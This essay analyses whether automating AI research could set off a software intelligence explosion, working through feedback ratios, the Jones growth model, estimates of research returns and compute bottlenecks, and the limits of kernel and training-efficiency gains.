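Suppose a company finds an algorithm that makes its search for algorithms 1 percent more productive. The extra output of the search later brings a further gain of 0.5 percent, which brings another 0.25 percent, and so on. The feedback ratio, written ρ, is the size of each gain divided by the one before it, here 0.5. If the original gain is s, the total is

s + ρs + ρ²s + … = s ÷ (1 − ρ).

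If the first gain, s, is 1 percent and each later gain is half the one before it (ρ = 0.5), the gains add up to 2 percent. The total would be about 1.1 percent with a ρ of 0.1 and 10 percent with a ρ of 0.9. If ρ is 1 or more, each gain is at least as large as the last, and the sum has no limit.

The ratio depends partly on how much the search is limited by computing. If a search spends most of its time waiting for engineers to check results, cheaper computing barely speeds it up.

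Whether automated search can keep speeding itself up also depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. For example, a second speedup of the Gemini kernel by the same factor would save less time than the first.

Slow deployment lowers the ratio too, because algorithms go out of date. If a kernel stays useful for 18 months and a company takes six months to deploy it, the company loses a third of the kernel's value.

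Even with a ratio above 1, the loop is slow if each round takes a long time. At a ratio of 1.2, the gains grow tenfold in about 13 rounds. That takes three months if a round lasts a week, but more than three years if every round needs a new model that takes three months to train. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts a leading company's training run at up to three months or more, but says companies can partly avoid the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training.

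### When does progress accelerate?

Economists usually study this question with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 for the economy as a whole. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Let E be the amount of research work. The model assumes that

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what extra researchers add. Doubling their number multiplies the pace by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

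When people do all the research, E doesn't depend on A, and progress slows down unless companies keep hiring. Now suppose AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = k × A for some constant k. Substituting this into the formula gives

growth rate of A = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate increases with A only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

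When research is fully automated, r is also the feedback ratio. In this model, 1 percent more research work eventually makes the software about r percent better than it would have been, and the better software then supplies r percent more research work.

The table shows how long it would take A to double for the first, fifth and tenth time. It sets β to 1 and uses a first doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for recent gains in training efficiency.

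| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth | 10 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Tenth | 29 months | 4.5 months | 11 days |

The step from A to E is easy to justify for software that makes models cheaper to run, because the company can run more copies for the same money. It is harder to justify for a better training method, which produces a more capable AI rather than more copies, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one brilliant one.

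*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) bases its model on this difference. AI research consists of many interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do at any given time. An efficiency gain lets AI do its own tasks with fewer resources, while a capability gain also shrinks the share that only humans can do. If that share is 20 percent of the work, then by Amdahl's law even unlimited AI labor could make research at most five times as fast. Faster kernels would not raise that limit, because they don't reduce the human share.

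### The case for a software explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought that automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI progress using chips that companies already own. Davidson and Houlden then modeled its speed and size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which contains the most recent version of the argument.

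Part of that case is the number of AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI agents produce roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands of human ones. Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current models.

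Software loops are also fast. A company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, but a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction.

The most important evidence is a set of estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compared software progress with the number of research papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the three fields to get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of A takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

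A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, although larger teams usually waste more effort. But lowering λ to 1 and keeping the same r only lengthens the time from a year and a half to just under two years. With the original figures, a tenfold acceleration requires the software to become about 370 times as good, and the larger assumption is that r stays above 1 throughout that improvement.

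### How well has anyone measured the returns?

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho tried to measure r from past data on research effort and software progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the results as mixed. Returns above 1 were possible, but the evidence was imperfect and varied across types of software. The best argument for measuring r this way is that it tests the acceleration condition against past research results, rather than assuming that smarter AI brings faster progress.

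Newer data haven't removed the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent range for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38. They also doubt their inputs. Counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that transformers took from computer vision. And because they had only an average rate of software progress, they had to assume the rate was constant.

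Their other method gives a lower figure. It divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs at OpenAI after November 2022. In natural logarithms, efficiency grew by 1.1 a year (about 3 times), computing by 1.3 (3.7 times) and staff by 0.85 (2.3 times). Computing made up about two-thirds of research spending, so

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

That is just below the threshold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho more recently guessed, the same calculation gives about 2.0, so the estimate of r is no more certain than the estimate of algorithmic progress.

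Past growth in computing probably makes r look too high. Companies trained larger models throughout the period, and some new methods help much more at large scale. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would be lower if computing stopped growing. They also say r could be higher because, among other reasons, most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training.

The model itself may fail when inputs grow very quickly. Economists tested it on inputs that grew by a few percent a year, not a thousandfold in a few years. With enough researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress within minutes, but real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

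### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as people or AI agents to plan them. A company with a fixed number of chips could make rapid progress if careful planning can replace most experiments. But if every new idea needs its own large test, millions of extra researchers would mostly be waiting for computing time.

Whitfill and Wu describe the possibilities with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other:

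- If σ is above 1, researchers can replace experiments, and r above 1 is enough for an explosion.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share of research input has to be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, the explosion needs ideas to get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

One estimate of σ uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. For each 1 percent fall in that relative price, the companies used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which favors an intelligence explosion.

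The result reverses if only experiments close in size to the company's largest models count. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and adjusting for this gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither figure is reliable. Both are based on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computing, so they set it to a third of training computing for every company and year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. An Epoch AI estimate from later in 2025 suggests that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much computing in 2024 as its final training runs.

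Small differences in σ below 1 also matter a great deal. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. If researchers and experiments have equal weight, the maximum speedup is

2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

| σ | Maximum speedup with unlimited researchers |
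|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.90 | 512 times |

A limit of 2 would rule out anything most people would call an explosion, but one of 512 would hardly matter for the first few years.

Ho and Whitfill also consider the middle case, with σ equal to 1. Since labor accounts for only about a third of research input, they divide their estimates of r by three. The central estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below 1.

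The reply to this objection is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs double, so the condition goes back to r above 1. Whitfill and Wu answer that the largest training runs become more efficient at the same rate. If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the largest run, the company can run no more of them than before.

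The central disagreement is whether small experiments remain informative as models grow. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives the right answer, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But this is a one-time gain unless AI keeps getting better at predicting results for large models from small tests. The history isn't encouraging. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) reported that the algorithms that most improve large models also need the most computing to find and test.

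### An estimate of the ratio in 2026

People still do much of AI research, so the feedback ratio today should be lower than r. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split it into three parts that a company could measure:

1. How much a more efficient training method raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
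2. How much each extra point on the index adds to research work.
3. How much extra research work improves the training methods.

Judging by how scores rise with computing, a 1 percent gain in training efficiency probably raises the index by about 0.065 points. For the third part, Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1, meaning that efficiency grows in proportion to research inputs, because both grew about threefold a year. Progress then keeps speeding itself up if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's researchers at least 15 percent more productive.

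The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, while in early 2025 it had little clear effect. Models gained about 16 points in between, so each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 percent. At that rate, a 1 percent gain at the start of the three steps adds 0.065 points, which leads to about 0.56 percent more research work and then 0.56 percent better training methods. The feedback ratio is therefore 0.56, and the original 1 percent gain grows to 2.3 percent in total.

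Two of those inputs are especially doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and other technical workers report gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The threefold rate of algorithmic progress is an older estimate, and the newer estimate is tenfold. The table shows what happens when only one of these inputs changes.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Gain in productivity from AI | Feedback ratio | Total from a 1% gain |
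|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4% |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3% |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 | 2.4% |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 | No limit |

The last row probably overstates the ratio because it applies the engineers' speedup to all research input, including experiments. If labor supplies only a third of that input, the ratio falls to 0.39. Research inputs have also grown faster recently. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. This makes the return on each unit of input lower than the tenfold rate alone suggests.

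On the other hand, the value of each extra point is probably rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over the past two years could therefore be too low for the newest models.

Faster research at one company isn't enough to show that the ratio exceeds 1. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in a year, mostly because of AI. But the models behind that gain also benefited from more chips and larger training runs, and the condition requires progress to accelerate without such growth in inputs.

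Experts who know this evidence still disagree. In a November 2026 debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent. Erdil said the evidence was too weak to be highly confident that the loop would continue through many tenfold improvements. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research, and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. The published ranges for r include values both above and below 1, so we can't use them to determine who is right.

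### How far can each kind of improvement go?

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that a program achieves. If a training program runs at 40 percent utilization, perfect kernels could make it 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point with 50 percent, which leaves room for a factor of two. Other routes have limits of their own:

| Route | Largest possible speedup | Source of the limit |
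|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels, starting at 40% utilization | 2.5 times | The chip's rated speed |
| One level of Strassen's algorithm | 1.14 times | The number of multiplications it avoids |
| Two levels of Strassen's algorithm | 1.31 times | The number of multiplications it avoids |
| Any exact multiplication algorithm, for 10,000-row matrices on an H100 | About 11 times | The chip's memory speed |
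| Better training methods and data | None known near present practice | |

The Strassen figures ignore the cost of the extra additions, and no known practical algorithm comes near the 11-fold limit.

Perfect kernels combined with one level of Strassen's algorithm would give a speedup of at most 2.5 × 8/7, or about 2.9 times. That would be worth a great deal of money, but it is far less than the 370-fold software improvement required in Chan and colleagues' scenario. About 91 successive savings of 1 percent would reach the 2.5-fold limit for kernels alone. Genewein and colleagues forecast that computing power will grow about 3.75-fold a year from cheaper chips and higher spending, so the whole 2.5-fold gain equals about eight months of that growth.

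A limited route can still speed up the search on others. If kernels became 2.5 times as fast, a company could run 2.5 times as many experiments and AI researchers, and it might find better training methods sooner. This would raise the pace once. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It ends when AI has used up the easy gains and the remaining progress depends on something AI can't yet improve.

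Training methods have more room to improve than kernels do. If Ho's tenfold estimate is right, the yearly gains in training efficiency are already larger than everything left to gain from kernels. Nobody knows where the limit on training efficiency is. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and James Tillman, discusses an estimate based on the Chinchilla scaling rule, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Tillman doubts the estimate, with good reason, because the rule comes from models that are nothing like such a brain.

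The gains have no known limit, but some may be out of reach with today's chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which a system's capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is the amount of computing used in training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also grows. Real methods probably depend less on scale than this, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale, is a milder example of the same effect.

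### What if the discoveries so far are nearly useless?

Suppose every algorithm AI has found is either galactic (faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice) or saves 1 percent. This assumption is more pessimistic than the evidence, since OpenAI reports a 20 percent saving on the cost of serving its models, but it shows which conclusions depend on how useful the discoveries are.

The evidence does not support the claim that AI-found algorithms are already driving a self-improvement loop. A galactic algorithm saves nothing in practice, so s is zero and stays zero whatever the feedback ratio. With a ratio of 0.56, a 1 percent saving eventually becomes 2.3 percent, equivalent to less than four days of algorithmic progress at the tenfold yearly rate. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving at the start of their paper as an example of AI speeding up AI research. The example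 shows that this can happen, but gives no reason to expect the effect to grow.

Forecasts based on the number of records broken would also fail, because a hundred algorithms with record growth rates would not help the next search if none had a practical use.

The growth model would still hold, because its estimates of r come from decades of research by people. If r is above 1 and AI learns to do all the research, progress will accelerate whether or not AlphaEvolve's schemes run on a chip. AI also contributes to research by writing code and running experiments. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

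The main objection to an explosion also still stands. If experiments limit progress, they do so no matter how good the algorithms found so far are.

### Do hard problems show research ability?

A useless algorithm might still be evidence that the AI that found it could do useful research. Patel makes this argument in his essay on mathematics. He had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but changed his mind after AI solved hundreds of open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI solves such problems by being very persistent and connecting ideas from neighboring fields, and that AI research rewards the same skills. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas that were already available.

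On this argument, the 3-SAT algorithm matters even though it has no practical use, because researchers had failed to find such an algorithm for decades. The discovery should change estimates of the AI's ability, which affects future research, but not estimates of today's computing costs.

Patel quotes a counterargument from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems "can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies need these abilities less than mathematicians do, because a mathematician wants to understand a subject, while a company only needs a training recipe that works. That distinction is fair, but someone still has to decide how to judge whether a recipe works.

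*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's objection that defining a good measure of progress is most of the job. Patel answers that many good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters a video game it has never played. He adds that researchers without special knowledge of other fields made most of the recent improvements in public training data. These measures make his case stronger for pre-training than for skills that are harder to score. In the TasteVal tests, Claude Opus 5.0 lost about half its efficiency when it had to devise its own measure of progress.

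Even an AI that was excellent at research would need to run experiments. Checking a proof takes little compute, but confirming that a training method works at full scale requires a large training run. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence about how much research labor AI could supply, but very weak evidence about how much that labor could achieve with a fixed number of chips. If labor accounts for a third of research input and σ is 1, ten times as many equally good researchers would raise research input by a factor of only 2.2, and a hundred times as many would raise it by a factor of 4.6.
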